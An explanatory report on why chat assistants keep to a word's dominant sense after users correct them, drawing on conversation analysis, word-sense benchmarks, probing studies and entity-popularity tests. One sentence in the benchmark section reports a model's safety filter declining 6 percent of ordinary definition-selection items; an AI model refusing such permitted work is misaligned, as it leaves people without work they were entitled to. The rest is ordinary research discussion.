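# Why assistants keep choosing the dominant word sense after users correct them

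## Ambiguous words and what a user's correction asks for

Many common words have more than one meaning. When someone uses such a word with a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude without further context, the assistant can ask which meaning they intend, but it usually answers without asking, and usually assumes the most common meaning. If the user corrects it, the next answer should be only about the meaning they intended. Sometimes the assistant still includes a fact or phrase from the rejected meaning, or returns to that meaning some messages later.

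For example, a user asks, "How much does a crane weigh?" The assistant answers about the machine, giving tonnages for tower and mobile cranes and briefly mentioning counterweights. The machine is its first reading, the meaning it adopts before any correction. The user writes, "I mean the bird", gets a second answer, and a little later asks, "How tall are they?"

If all goes well, the assistant makes a full switch to the bird sense. Its second answer gives the bird's weight, a few kilograms for most species, and doesn't mention machinery. It then answers the question about height with the height of a standing bird.

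A worse second answer gives the bird's weight but adds that it varies with "model and configuration", or ends by comparing the bird with a tower crane, which the user is no longer asking about. Residue is any wording, fact or structure left over from the rejected reading. Structure is the hardest kind to spot. If the first answer sorted machines into light, medium and heavy duty, and the second sorts birds the same way, every sentence in the second may be true even though its outline was designed for machines.

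The assistant can also relapse, which means that it follows the correction in its second answer but returns to the rejected reading when it answers the last question. "They" in that question has to refer to something earlier in the conversation, which mentions two kinds of crane, and the assistant gives the height of a tower crane.

### Senses and how often people use them

A word sense is one of the distinct meanings a word can have. People can differ on how many senses a word has. In *Word-Sense Disambiguation Using Statistical Models of Roget's Categories Trained on Large Corpora* (1992), the computational linguist David Yarowsky remarked that "sense" is not a well-defined concept. For his own purposes, he counted the categories under which Roget's Thesaurus lists a word. There is little room for disagreement about the senses of "crane", which is one reason it makes a good test word. It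 appears again, as bird and machine, among the ten examples in Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995).

Linguists distinguish homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, from polysemy, where the meanings are related. Mole the animal and mole the chemist's unit of quantity are homonyms. Generous is polysemous, because its meanings in "a generous person", "a generous helping" and "a generous disposition" overlap. Crane falls between the two, because the machine was named after the long-necked bird, but that connection doesn't help someone asking about a crane's weight. For a correction, how much of the first answer still applies matters more than whether the meanings are related, and none of it applies when a user moves from the machine to the bird.

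Names raise the same difficulty. Georgia is a country and an American state, and many people, companies and books share names with others. Shared names are much like homonyms, except that no dictionary lists everything they can refer to, and new uses keep appearing.

The uses of a word rarely spread evenly over its senses. Kilgarriff (2004), in *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word*, gave a statistical argument for why one should expect this. It starts from Zipf's law, the observation that in any large body of text a few words are very frequent and a huge number are very rare. In its simplest form the law implies that the number of words occurring exactly x times is proportional to 1/(x(x+1)). Kilgarriff assumed that senses follow the same pattern, and that a word with two senses is simply two senses drawn at random. Now consider such a word that occurs 101 times in all:

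- For a split of 100 to 1, the number of possible pairs is proportional to 1/(100 × 101) × 1/(1 × 2), or 1 in 20,200.
- For a split of 51 to 50, it is proportional to 1/(51 × 52) × 1/(50 × 51), or 1 in 6,762,600.

The lopsided split is about 335 times as likely as the even one. Rare senses far outnumber common ones, so a common one paired at random will nearly always be matched with a rare one. When Kilgarriff replaced the idealised law with real word counts from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, the ratio fell to 99, which is still large.

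The model's assumptions are crude, and Kilgarriff called them "patently untrue" before using them. For example, the senses of one word are often related. He therefore compared the model with SemCor, a collection of texts in which people had labelled words with their senses by hand. For two-sense words that occur about 100 times, the model predicts that the most common sense accounts for 92 to 95 percent of uses. In SemCor, the most common sense still dominated, but it accounted for only 79 percent of uses, though this figure is based on just 16 words.

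Kilgarriff thought that dictionaries explained part of the gap. Lexicographers give the "generous disposition" reading its own entry only if it is fairly common, so dictionaries leave out the most lopsided cases of this kind. But the fish and the weapon called "pike" need separate entries however rare either is, because neither can pass as a variant of the other. If that is right, words with sharply separate senses should be more skewed toward one sense than the SemCor average. "Crane" seems to be such a word.

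In the text that Yarowsky counted, however, crane is almost evenly split. Grolier's Encyclopedia used it 36 times for the bird and 38 times for the machine. Mole meant the chemist's unit 95 times there, the animal 46 times and the skin blemish 13 times, an order that few people would guess from everyday conversation. A statistical tendency across many words doesn't determine how often one particular word takes each sense, and the counts for that word change with the text. A word's dominant sense is the one it has most often in a particular body of text. Crane will usually mean the bird in a field guide to wetlands and the machine in a builders' trade magazine.

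Kilgarriff concluded from this that a program that identifies the most common sense of a word in a given subject area might do better than one that tries to work out the sense of each occurrence. Makers of translation software had long applied this idea by using a different lexicon for each domain. For a chat assistant, the relevant text is its training data, and outsiders can seldom count the senses in it. Researchers therefore have to test, rather than look up in a dictionary, whether the machine is the dominant sense of "crane" for a particular assistant, as the experiments on frequency bias do.

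### Third-position repair

People often misunderstand one another's words and correct the misunderstanding within seconds. In conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that works from detailed transcripts of recorded talk, the crane user's "I mean the bird" is called third-position repair. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives the classic account. A speaker says something (first position), the listener's reply shows a misunderstanding (second position), and the speaker, who could not have known of it before the reply, corrects it (third position).

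In one of Schegloff's recordings, from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing out shelters. She tells him that she means the roads. He says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds of silence, begins to name closed roads without her having to repeat the question.

Schegloff found that such repairs draw on four components, nearly always in the same order. The first is "no" or "oh". The second accepts what the other person has just said, and occurs almost only when that person has apologised or made an excuse. The third rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean X"). The fourth is the repair itself, most often in the form "I mean Y". Speakers freely omit components, but they are most likely to keep the fourth, which can stand alone, as in "I mean the bird".

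On Schegloff's account, the repair proper gives the listener another opportunity to respond to the original turn, now understood differently. A user's correction asks for the same thing. A user who writes "I mean the bird" wants the original question about weight answered for the bird. An assistant that replies only with an apology, or with the information that "crane" can also refer to a bird, has not yet answered it. The assistant also has to keep the new reading afterwards, so that "they" means birds until the user moves on.

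Conversation analysts class this move as *self*-repair. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Third position repair*, define it as a repair initiated by whoever produced the original trouble, after the other party's talk has revealed the problem. This distinction matters for reading the research because the crane user is clarifying their own words, and they are the authority on what those words meant. They are not accusing the assistant of a factual error, and everything it said about tower cranes may be true.

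Correcting a word sense differs from disputing a sum. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five language models mathematics questions, some of them unanswerable. They then challenged the answers by asking whether the model was sure or by suggesting the number 36, which was wrong for every question that had an answer. A model is right to resist a wrong suggestion, but it has no similar reason to resist a user who says "I mean the bird". Results from mathematics can show how readily a model changes its answer under challenge, but they combine the skill of revising an answer with that of judging whether to revise it, and the crane case mainly requires revising.

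Lachenmaier and colleagues say there is little research on how language models respond to third-position repair. In an early effort, *No that's not what I meant*, Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues (2023) collected and released a set of such repairs for question-answering systems. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024), which studies corrections to models that handle both images and text, attributes the neglect to a lack of suitable data and to researchers underestimating how much repair matters in dialogue.

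Real users make these corrections. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, drawn from the complete chat histories donated by 36 American undergraduates. One of their categories covers messages in which a student rephrases, corrects or narrows a request after ChatGPT has misread it. Typical openings are "I mean" and "no I meant". One student wrote "no i meant why would the author not just stop it", another "no i mean without using boolean", and a third "i meant Hammett: 'Crooked Souls'".

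In most of the published examples, the user restores a condition or focus that the first answer missed. The Hammett message is most like the crane case, because the student specifies which author and story they meant. The logs show what users' corrections look like, but Ammari and colleagues did not count corrections of word sense separately, so their study doesn't establish how common those are.

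The same logs also show corrections failing in two ways unrelated to ambiguous words. In one session, a student debugging a program kept complaining that the answers did not work. ChatGPT apologised each time but never produced a working fix, so an apology is weak evidence that an assistant has changed its interpretation. In another, ChatGPT wrongly rejected a valid variable name, and the student objected with "its fine its right". ChatGPT thanked the student for the kind words. It missed the correction, likely because the message contained neither "no" nor "I mean".

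### What a chat model reads before it answers

Older dialogue systems handled corrections by explicitly tracking the state of the conversation. Morena Danieli's 1990s paper *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes DIALOGOS, a telephone service for Italian railway timetables. It separates non-understanding, where the system gets nothing usable from an utterance and detects this, from misunderstanding, where the system gets the wrong information and continues. In one call, a passenger asks to go to Roma. The speech recogniser returns "Arona", another Italian town, and the system asks where the trip to Arona will start. The caller answers, "I said that I was going to Roma". DIALOGOS had expected a departure city. It drops that expectation, returns to the context of the earlier utterance, replaces Arona with Roma as the arrival city, and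 asks the caller to confirm.

The crane conversation is a misunderstanding in Danieli's sense, and as in the railway call only the user is in a position to notice. But a chat model keeps no labelled field for "meaning of crane" that a correction could overwrite. What carries a conversation from one message to the next is its text. For each new reply the surrounding software gives the model the transcript, which contains the user's messages and the assistant's own answers in order, with markers showing who wrote what. The model then produces its reply piece by piece, each piece depending on all the text before it. (Providers store intermediate calculations to save work, and products may add instructions or shorten very long conversations, but the principle is the same.)

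Lachenmaier and colleagues simulated longer conversations by adding a follow-up message to exchanges they had already recorded and sending the full text back to the model.

When a user who asked about cranes writes "I mean the bird", the transcript already contains the original question and perhaps a hundred words on tonnage, counterweights and lifting capacity. The four-word correction is added to that text without removing any of it. By the time the user asks "How tall are they?", the transcript contains a paragraph about machines and another about birds, and the model can read both.

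Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes a related problem from his own working sessions. He told a model that he would return to a software framework and unify it later, but needed to get away from it today. The model replied with warm agreement and the promise of a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". The transcript then contained both his commitment and its more recent reversal. The example shows how a mistaken reading becomes part of the context for later replies, though the evidence is slight. Bensen chose and coded the cases alone, and this one concerns a plan, not a word.

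The old answer may still do no harm. A competent human reader of the same transcript would see at once that the answer about the machine was a mistake, and a model may well do the same. Experiments on anchoring can test whether an earlier answer influences later ones more than it should.

Two questions therefore need separate answers: why the first reading was the dominant one, and why the correction did not fully replace it. They are easy to confuse in the crane conversation because both failures favour the machine sense. Reversing the conversation separates them. Suppose the user had been chatting about wetlands, so the assistant first answered about the bird, and the user then wrote "I mean the machine". If the machine is the dominant sense in the training data, frequency now favours the correction and only the earlier answer works against it, so frequency can't explain any bird facts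 that linger in the next reply. Or suppose the user opens a fresh conversation with "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" If that reply mentions counterweights, the cause can't be an earlier answer, because there was none.

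## How word frequency shapes the first reading

An assistant that receives the question "How much does a crane weigh?" has two things to go on: how often people use the word for each meaning, and whatever the surrounding text suggests. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two, and it is easiest to follow in the form of odds:

odds (machine : bird, given the context) = prior odds (machine : bird) × P(c₁ | machine) / P(c₁ | bird) × P(c₂ | machine) / P(c₂ | bird) × …

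The prior odds come from frequency alone. Each fraction is the probability that someone who means the machine would write a particular piece of context (c₁, c₂ and so on), divided by the probability that someone who means the bird would write it. A fraction above 1 favours the machine, one below 1 favours the bird, and 1 changes nothing. Multiplying the fractions assumes that the pieces of context are independent for a given sense, which is only roughly true. "Marsh" and "reeds" tend to appear together, so a reader who counts both in full overstates the case for the bird.

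To put invented numbers on the crane conversation, suppose people mean the machine four times as often as the bird, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 for the machine. A question about weight fits both senses equally well, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the machine has a probability of 80 percent. If the user had mentioned a marsh, which people who mean the bird are ten times as likely to do, the odds would have dropped to 4 to 10 and the machine's probability to 29 percent. Now the user writes, "I mean the bird." If this favours the bird by 200 to 1, the odds fall to 4 to 200 and the machine's probability to about 2 percent.

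The figure of 200 is probably too low, since hardly anyone who wants to know about the machine would write that sentence. The result also doesn't depend much on the prior. Even if the machine accounted for 95 percent of uses, the top of the range in Kilgarriff's model, the prior odds would be 19 to 1, and the same correction would reduce the probability that the user means the machine to about 9 percent. For that probability to be 50 percent after the correction, the machine would need to account for 99.5 percent of all uses. Frequency therefore explains the first answer well, but it can't by itself explain why a reading persists after a clear correction. Either the assistant gives the correction too little weight, or something else in the transcript favours the machine.

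Vague corrections are weaker evidence of which sense of "crane" the user meant. "That doesn't sound right" might come from someone who meant the bird or from someone who doubts the tonnage. If the reply is only twice as likely to come from someone who meant the bird, the probability of the machine sense falls from 80 to 67 percent, and it is reasonable for the assistant to keep that reading.

The formula also doesn't explain residue, because it gives only the probability that the user means one sense or the other. An answer that gives the bird's weight and then mentions "model and configuration" has already settled on the bird, and no prior, however lopsided, is a reason to mix the two senses.

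All this describes an ideal reader. Whether language models weigh frequency and context in anything like these proportions is a question for experiments.

### Choosing the right definition

Most of the evidence comes from word sense disambiguation, a long-standing task in which a program works out what a word means in a given sentence. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) made the task multiple choice in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* The model reads a sentence and picks from the definitions that the lexical database WordNet gives for one word in it. In one item the speaker hears parts of the building overhead cracking, and "building" could mean a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction trade, or the people inside.

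The natural baseline is a rule that ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most frequent sense, as counted in SemCor. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, applied such a rule to almost the same test items and got 61.3 percent right. That is a high score for a method that never looks at the context, and it shows how far frequency alone can carry a first reading. Of the 16 language models that Meconi and colleagues tested, only the smallest failed to beat the baseline. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 82.3. (The score is F1, which equals the percentage correct when a system answers every item.)

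*Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Maru, Conia and colleagues, 2022) introduced two harder tests that bear more directly on rarer senses. The first, 42D, tests how systems handle the least frequent senses and senses missing from their training data. Its sentences come from 42 subject areas, and according to Philippov and colleagues, the right answer is never the first sense listed in WordNet, which is normally the most common. A rule that always picked the first sense would therefore score zero. GPT-4o scored 76.8, far higher than a model that relied mainly on frequency would have. That is only 5.5 points below its result on the main test, and some of the drop may come from unfamiliar subject matter.

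On the second test, hardEN, GPT-4o scored only 45.6, but this score does not measure performance on rare senses alone. Maru and colleagues built hardEN from items that none of the systems they examined could solve, so most supervised systems (those trained on sentences with hand-labelled senses) score zero by construction. The systems may have failed an item because the sense is rare, because WordNet makes a distinction too fine for anyone to draw reliably, or because the label in the answer key is wrong.

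Errors don't always favour the dominant sense. In the sample that Meconi and colleagues analysed by hand, one of GPT-4o's worst errors was to define "started", in a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street", as "move or jump suddenly, as if in surprise or alarm", which is surely the rarer sense. An overall error rate therefore doesn't measure frequency bias, though it does set an upper limit on it.

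That ceiling had fallen considerably by mid-2026. In June and July, Philippov and colleagues tested newer models on the same kind of task, after three lexicographers had reviewed 363 suspicious items in the main test and relabeled 211 of them. All scores below are percentages on the 4,861 items that remained.

| System | Labels of Maru and colleagues | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, similar senses merged |
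|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| Always the most frequent sense | 61.3 | 61.6 | 76.6 |

The lexicographers saw only items on which versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the old label, so the corrections could hardly have lowered that model's score. But Fable 5 was released after the items were selected, and its score rose nearly as much. An older Claude model answered the 6 percent of items that Fable 5's safety filter declined.

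These totals don't separate common senses from rare ones, but they do give a lower bound on accuracy for the rarer senses. With the corrected labels, the most frequent sense is wrong on 38.4 percent of items, and GPT-5.5 made errors on 4.4 percent. Even if all those errors fell on items with a rarer sense, the model still got 89 percent of such items right. With the older labels, the same calculation gives lower bounds of 79 percent for GPT-5.5 and only 54 percent for GPT-4o. The last column is the most relevant for a word like "crane", because no sensible grouping of senses merges the bird with the machine. The lower bound for GPT-5.5 in that column is 94 percent.

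In one item, the models chose a less common sense of a word where a human annotator had chosen the most common one. The item was a news report about American companies winning stakes in two of ten "fields" at an auction. The annotator had labeled the word as a piece of cleared land, but all three lexicographers and all three models chose the kind of field that has something valuable underneath, such as oil.

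WordNet lists senses roughly from most to least frequent, so a model might score well just by favouring the top of the list. Meconi and colleagues found that shuffling the definitions lowered the average score, with the largest drop in the smallest model. Philippov and colleagues repeated the test with five strong models. Shuffling cut the share of items whose first option was correct from 61.6 to 25.2 percent, yet accuracy fell by only 0.23 points on average, and the models picked the same sense as before shuffling about 96 percent of the time. This rules out a crude reliance on position but not a learned preference for common senses, because a model could still favour the common meaning of "field" wherever its definition appeared.

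A larger difference between these tests and the crane conversation is that every test item includes a sentence meant to settle the word's sense and a list of the possible senses. "How much does a crane weigh?" comes with neither. A model could score 100 percent on definition selection and still answer that question about the machine every time, because without context it has only frequency to go on. The scores do show that current models can usually use context to identify a rarer sense, and the correction "I mean the bird" is about as strong as context can be.

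### Where frequency still shows

Translation can test which sense of a word someone has understood without giving them a list of senses to choose from. German has separate words for the machine (*Kran*) and the bird (*Kranich*), so a German translation of "crane" shows which sense the translator chose. The benchmark *DiBiMT* uses this property. Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues built the first version by hand in 2022, with ambiguous nouns and verbs in five language combinations. Each sentence contains one ambiguous word and comes with translations of that word that people have marked as good or bad.

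In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, a survey of the field, Navigli (2026) answers no, and the DiBiMT results are a main reason. GPT-4 translated the ambiguous word suitably about 70 percent of the time on average, and about 60 percent in some languages. Translation systems that made these mistakes still scored high on general quality measures, because one wrong noun barely affects the score of a long text. In the later journal version, *DiBiMT*, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025) likewise report that systems perform worst when an ambiguous word has one of its infrequent meanings.

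Navigli concludes that models tend to default to frequent meanings, both when they pick definitions and when they translate. That seems right for the models in the survey, but most of its evidence covers models no newer than GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The 2026 scores on definition selection are much higher, and translation may have improved too. Still, translation resembles a chat answer more closely than definition selection does, because the model has to produce text in the right sense without first seeing the options.

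The survey also describes a test by Yae and colleagues (2024), who replaced the ambiguous word in each sentence with an invented one and kept the original senses as the answer options. GPT-4's score fell from about 70 percent on ordinary multiple-choice items to about 56 percent with invented words. Smaller models fell below 40 percent, barely better than guessing. Navigli takes this as a sign that models rely partly on what they already know about a word, including how often it has each sense.

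Models make more mistakes with invented words, but so would the ideal reader in the odds formula. The prior odds for an invented word are close to even, so a reader who had been making good use of the prior has only the sentence to go on and will make more mistakes. The drop shows that models use knowledge of the word, but not that they give frequency too much weight. Testing that would require comparing items where frequency favors the right sense with items where it favors the wrong one.

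Philippov and colleagues tested how training labels affect older supervised systems, rather than chat models. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 sense-labelled words in SemCor, the text such systems are usually trained on. Its labels differed from the human ones in 21 percent of cases, and the share of words labelled with the first-listed sense fell from 73.7 to 68.1 percent. They then retrained three systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test items with a rarer sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on items with the first sense.

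It seems that the human annotators chose the dominant sense too readily and that the systems learned the habit from them. The retrained systems also scored higher on older test sets that people had labelled without GPT-5.5's help, which imitation of GPT-5.5 alone would not explain. Chat models don't learn word senses from labels like these, so the result applies to them only loosely. It does show that a preference for dominant senses can be stronger than the evidence supports, and that changing the training data can reduce it.

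*Prompt Balance Matters* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2025) tested whether examples in the prompt have a similar effect. It gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 sample sentences for each sense of a word before asking about a new sentence, and varied how evenly the samples covered the senses. For "bank", the most lopsided version had seven examples of the financial institution, four of the riverside and one each of two rarer senses, while the even version had one of each. The balance hardly mattered in English, where GPT-4o scored 0.81 with both versions, but in Spanish it scored 0.70 with the lopsided examples and 0.60 with the even ones.

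The paper concludes that unbalanced examples can cause wrong predictions in languages other than English, and it recommends balancing them. This is hard to accept because, in its own Spanish and Italian results, both models did best with the unbalanced version. The balanced version also contained far fewer examples (four for "bank", against thirteen), so the design can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of quantity. This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a run of examples in one sense biases a model toward that sense.

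### Inside the network

A model might distinguish a rarer sense of a word internally and still write about the common one. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word or piece of a word, and the model derives the probabilities of the next word from the last layer's vector. A middle layer may compute clearly different vectors for "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine, but this affects the answer only if later layers use the difference to change the next word's probabilities.

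Several studies find that a word's senses are furthest apart in a model's middle layers. Navigli's survey cites one on DeBERTa-v3, an encoder model (a kind that reads a whole text at once and doesn't write replies). DeBERTa-v3 separated senses best around its seventh and eighth layers and clearly less well near its output.

In August 2026, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra looked for the same pattern in three models that do generate text: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B (*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*). They gave each model pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "crane" for a bird wading through shallow water and for a machine lifting a steel beam. At every layer they measured the distance between the vectors for the two sentences and how much the model's predictions of the next word differed.

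In Qwen, the largest of the three models, the median distance between the vectors for two senses rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle and fell back to 0.42 in the late ones. Even as the vectors became more alike in the late layers, the predictions kept diverging and differed most at the end. The other two models showed the same rise and partial fall in distance. To check that the late vectors still affected the predictions, Scott and colleagues copied a vector from one sentence into the processing of the other. When the vector came from a late layer, about 95 percent of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence it came from.

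In their last experiment, the one closest to the crane problem, Scott and colleagues blanked out one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. In Llama, this shrank the distance between the two senses by about 14 percent at most, but it shrank the difference between the predictions by 95 to 100 percent. The senses were still well separated inside the model, but its output barely reflected that separation. In GPT-2 and Qwen, blanking an early layer damaged both the separation and the difference between predictions, so the Llama result does not hold for language models in general.

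This is limited evidence because Scott and colleagues didn't compare dominant senses with rarer ones. No undamaged model in their study represented a rarer sense internally and then wrote about the common one. Such a case would have been hard to find, because they kept a pair of sentences only if the model's predictions for the two clearly differed. If the model read a word in its dominant sense in both sentences, that pair would probably have been excluded at the start.

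The paper also describes measuring at the ambiguous word itself, which is puzzling because these models read from left to right and both crane sentences begin with "The crane". The network has received identical text at that point, so its vectors must be identical. Any difference for this pair has to come from later words, and it may reflect water and steel as much as the two senses of "crane". The Llama result is best taken as a demonstration that a model's output can fail to match its internal separation of the senses. Nobody in this literature has yet tested whether this happens when a chat model returns to the machine sense after a correction.

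### Human readers

People favour dominant senses too. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2022) summarises experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which readers of a homonym almost always activated its dominant meaning, even when the sentence supported the other one. An activated meaning is available in the reader's mind, but the reader doesn't necessarily settle on it. Someone who reads about a crane wading through a marsh may briefly have the machine in mind and still understand the sentence.

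Trott and Bergen also have data closer to the neutral crane question. Students rated how strongly they experience the thing a word refers to through sight, touch, hand movement and so on. The ratings covered 112 ambiguous words, each in four different sentences. Older ratings of the same words shown alone were closer, on average, to the ratings for the dominant sense. The effect was small but reliable. This suggests that without context, people's idea of a word also leans toward its dominant meaning.

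An assistant that first takes "crane" to mean the machine is doing something ordinary. It compares less well with people after the user objects. The chief engineer in Schegloff's recording needed only one correction to switch from shelters to roads.

### When the dominant sense is the right bet

When context doesn't help and both mistakes are equally bad, choosing the likelier sense minimises errors. At odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the machine, an assistant that always answers about the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time. One that answers about the bird in a fifth of conversations, chosen at random, is wrong 32 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). So if the odds are right, the first reading in the crane conversation is not a fault that training should remove.

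The odds a model learns for each sense of a word may be wrong for its users. It learns how often writers mention each sense, but what matters is how often people who ask this question in this product mean each one. Text about building sites may fill the training data with mentions of cranes as machines, even if nobody asks how much those machines weigh. In an app for birdwatchers, the bird should be the more likely meaning. Where the two senses are almost equally common, as in the encyclopedia that Yarowsky counted, choosing the machine is little better than tossing a coin.

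One mistake can also be worse than the other. If the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the machine, the assistant should answer about the bird only if misreading a user who meant the bird is more than four times as bad as misreading one who meant the machine. That is hard to imagine for a question about weight, because either mistake is obvious and the user can correct it in four words. Guessing is riskier when the answer doesn't show which sense the assistant assumed. If someone asks whether cranes are dangerous and the assistant replies, "Yes, keep your distance", the advice fits both the bird and the machine, so the user can't tell whether there is anything to correct.

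## Shared names and search summaries

When several people or things share a name, the most famous one corresponds to a word's dominant sense. "Abe Lincoln" usually means the American president, but someone who asks what instrument Abe Lincoln played means the trombonist of the same name. The odds formula also works for names, with popularity in place of sense frequency.

Researchers usually measure the popularity of each person or thing that shares a name by how often people view its Wikipedia page. Page views count readers rather than mentions, so they are only a rough guide to how often each one appears in a model's training data. They may be a better guide to what users ask about.

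### Finding the right Abe Lincoln

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduces AmbER, a test of retrievers, the programs that find pages relevant to a question. It uses shared names such as Abe Lincoln, which belongs to both the president and a musician. A retriever that returns the president's page for "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" may return that page for any question containing the name. The test therefore also includes "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", and a retriever must find the right page for both questions to show that it can tell the two men apart.

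To generate the questions automatically, Chen and colleagues collected shared names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ranked the bearers of each name by Wikipedia page views in October 2019. They kept only facts that could identify one bearer. This excluded questions such as "Where was Abe Lincoln born?", because everyone with that name has a birthplace. They also checked that the answer appeared near the start of the right Wikipedia page. They then used templates to turn the facts into about 80,000 questions, claims and database-style queries covering 7,330 names. One part of the test covers people, and the other covers things of different types, such as Apple the company, the band and the film.

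They tried four retrievers. TF-IDF matches words, giving rare words more weight. DPR compares vectors computed for the question and for each page. BLINK and Bootleg first work out which person or thing a name refers to. These are the results, in percent, for questions about people:

| Retriever | Right page ranked first: most popular bearer | Right page ranked first: rarer bearers | Namesake ranked above right page: most popular bearer | Namesake ranked above right page: rarer bearers |
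|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 27.9 | 76.1 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 27.0 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 3.7 | 28.7 |

All four systems did worse on the rarer bearers of a name. Chen and colleagues say that namesakes were confused twice as often in these cases, which understates the difference, since the ratio in this table runs from just under 3 to more than 10. For the question about the instrument, BLINK ranked the president first, John Wilkes Booth second and the trombonist sixth. Even Bootleg, the best of the four, found the right page for every question about a name in only 36 percent of cases.

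The TF-IDF result is surprising because the method only matches words and isn't trained on who is famous. Chen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have longer Wikipedia pages, which may raise their scores. If so, search results can favor the common meaning before any language model is involved.

The model that read the pages was much less of a problem than the system that chose them. On names of things, a model given the right page scored 85.1 percent on questions about the most popular bearer of a name and 81.8 percent on questions about rarer ones, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Given 20 pages chosen by DPR instead, it scored 31.3 and 20.4 percent. The questions were clear enough that seven people, choosing among three pages for a sample of about 120 questions, were right at least 98 percent of the time.

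AmbER therefore shows that retrieval can favour a famous namesake even when the question refers to someone else. The retrievers are old and searched only Wikipedia, so the percentages don't describe a current search engine. The test also includes no conversations or corrections. "How much does a crane weigh?" would not qualify for the test, because both kinds of crane have a weight.

### When a model knows both readings

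A chat model that answers without searching can make a similar mistake. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Jaguar, Apple and Amazon. They first checked that every model could write sensibly about both readings, for example "fruit Apple" and "company Apple". They then asked each model to group a list of names by what the names had in common, and used the grouping as a sign of which reading it preferred. All six models treated Jaguar and the other animal names as animals, but surnames such as Ford and Boeing as companies.

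In the main test, Sedova and colleagues asked for a property that should show which meaning of a name was intended, such as the founding year of Apple or the gender of Amazon. They scored whether the model answered about the intended meaning, not whether its facts were correct. The models chose the right meaning 85.4 percent of the time when it was the one they preferred, and 74.5 percent of the time when it was not. Without further help, no model treated Amazon or Nike as a figure from myth. Mixtral replied that Amazon.com is a company and so has no gender.

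A second version of each question named the type, as in "the founding year of company Apple". This resembles asking about "a crane, the bird" in a single message. Naming the type raised the scores to 99.0 percent for preferred readings, but only to 85.1 percent for the others. Mixtral answered that Boeing is not a person when asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing". GPT-4o missed 5 of the 49 names when the type was given, and Llama-3-70B missed none.

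Some of the properties are ambiguous. The test uses speed to pick out Jaguar the animal, but a car also has a speed, which may be one reason the models fell short even on their preferred readings. All six models are at least two years old. The study still shows that a model can know a reading and not apply it. Every question came in a fresh message, so this is evidence about first readings, not about whether a reading persists after a correction.

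Sedova and colleagues also asked the models to confirm their own answers. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that same date as the correct one. Asking a model whether it has identified the right person may not reveal much about what it will write.

### Choosing a famous name

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues studied popularity in multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (August 2026). For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, and the researchers used Wikipedia page views to choose which three to show the models. In one version of a question, the wrong options were all more popular than the right answer, and in another they were all less popular. The question and the right answer usually stayed the same across versions.

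The last of six versions replaced the right answer with "none of the above" and offered it alongside the most popular wrong answer and two of the least popular. The 22 open models mostly avoided "none of the above", choosing it only 11 percent of the time, while they chose the most popular name 34 percent of the time. Abdallah and colleagues read this as a strong preference for famous names. But the other 55 percent must have gone to the two obscure names, an average of about 27 percent each, so the famous name was chosen only somewhat more often than an obscure one. The models also varied widely. On one of the four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B chose "none of the above" 3.2 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6 percent of the time.

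A fairer test of popularity compares the version where the right answer is the least popular option with the one where it is the most popular. Llama-3-8B scored almost the same in both on that question set, with 45.5 percent when the right answer was least popular and 44.9 when it was most popular. Stronger commercial models did better when the right answer was the most popular option. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.7 to 67.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.4 to 64.6. So popularity does seem to sway some models' choices enough to be a concern, though the effect is much smaller than the study's most dramatic figures.

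Abdallah and colleagues also tried reducing each option's probability according to its popularity. For the eight models they highlight, this raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points when the right answer was the least popular option and 2.2 points when it was the most popular. Penalising popular options is bound to help in the first case. The method needs a fixed list of options with known popularity, which an open question about cranes doesn't have.

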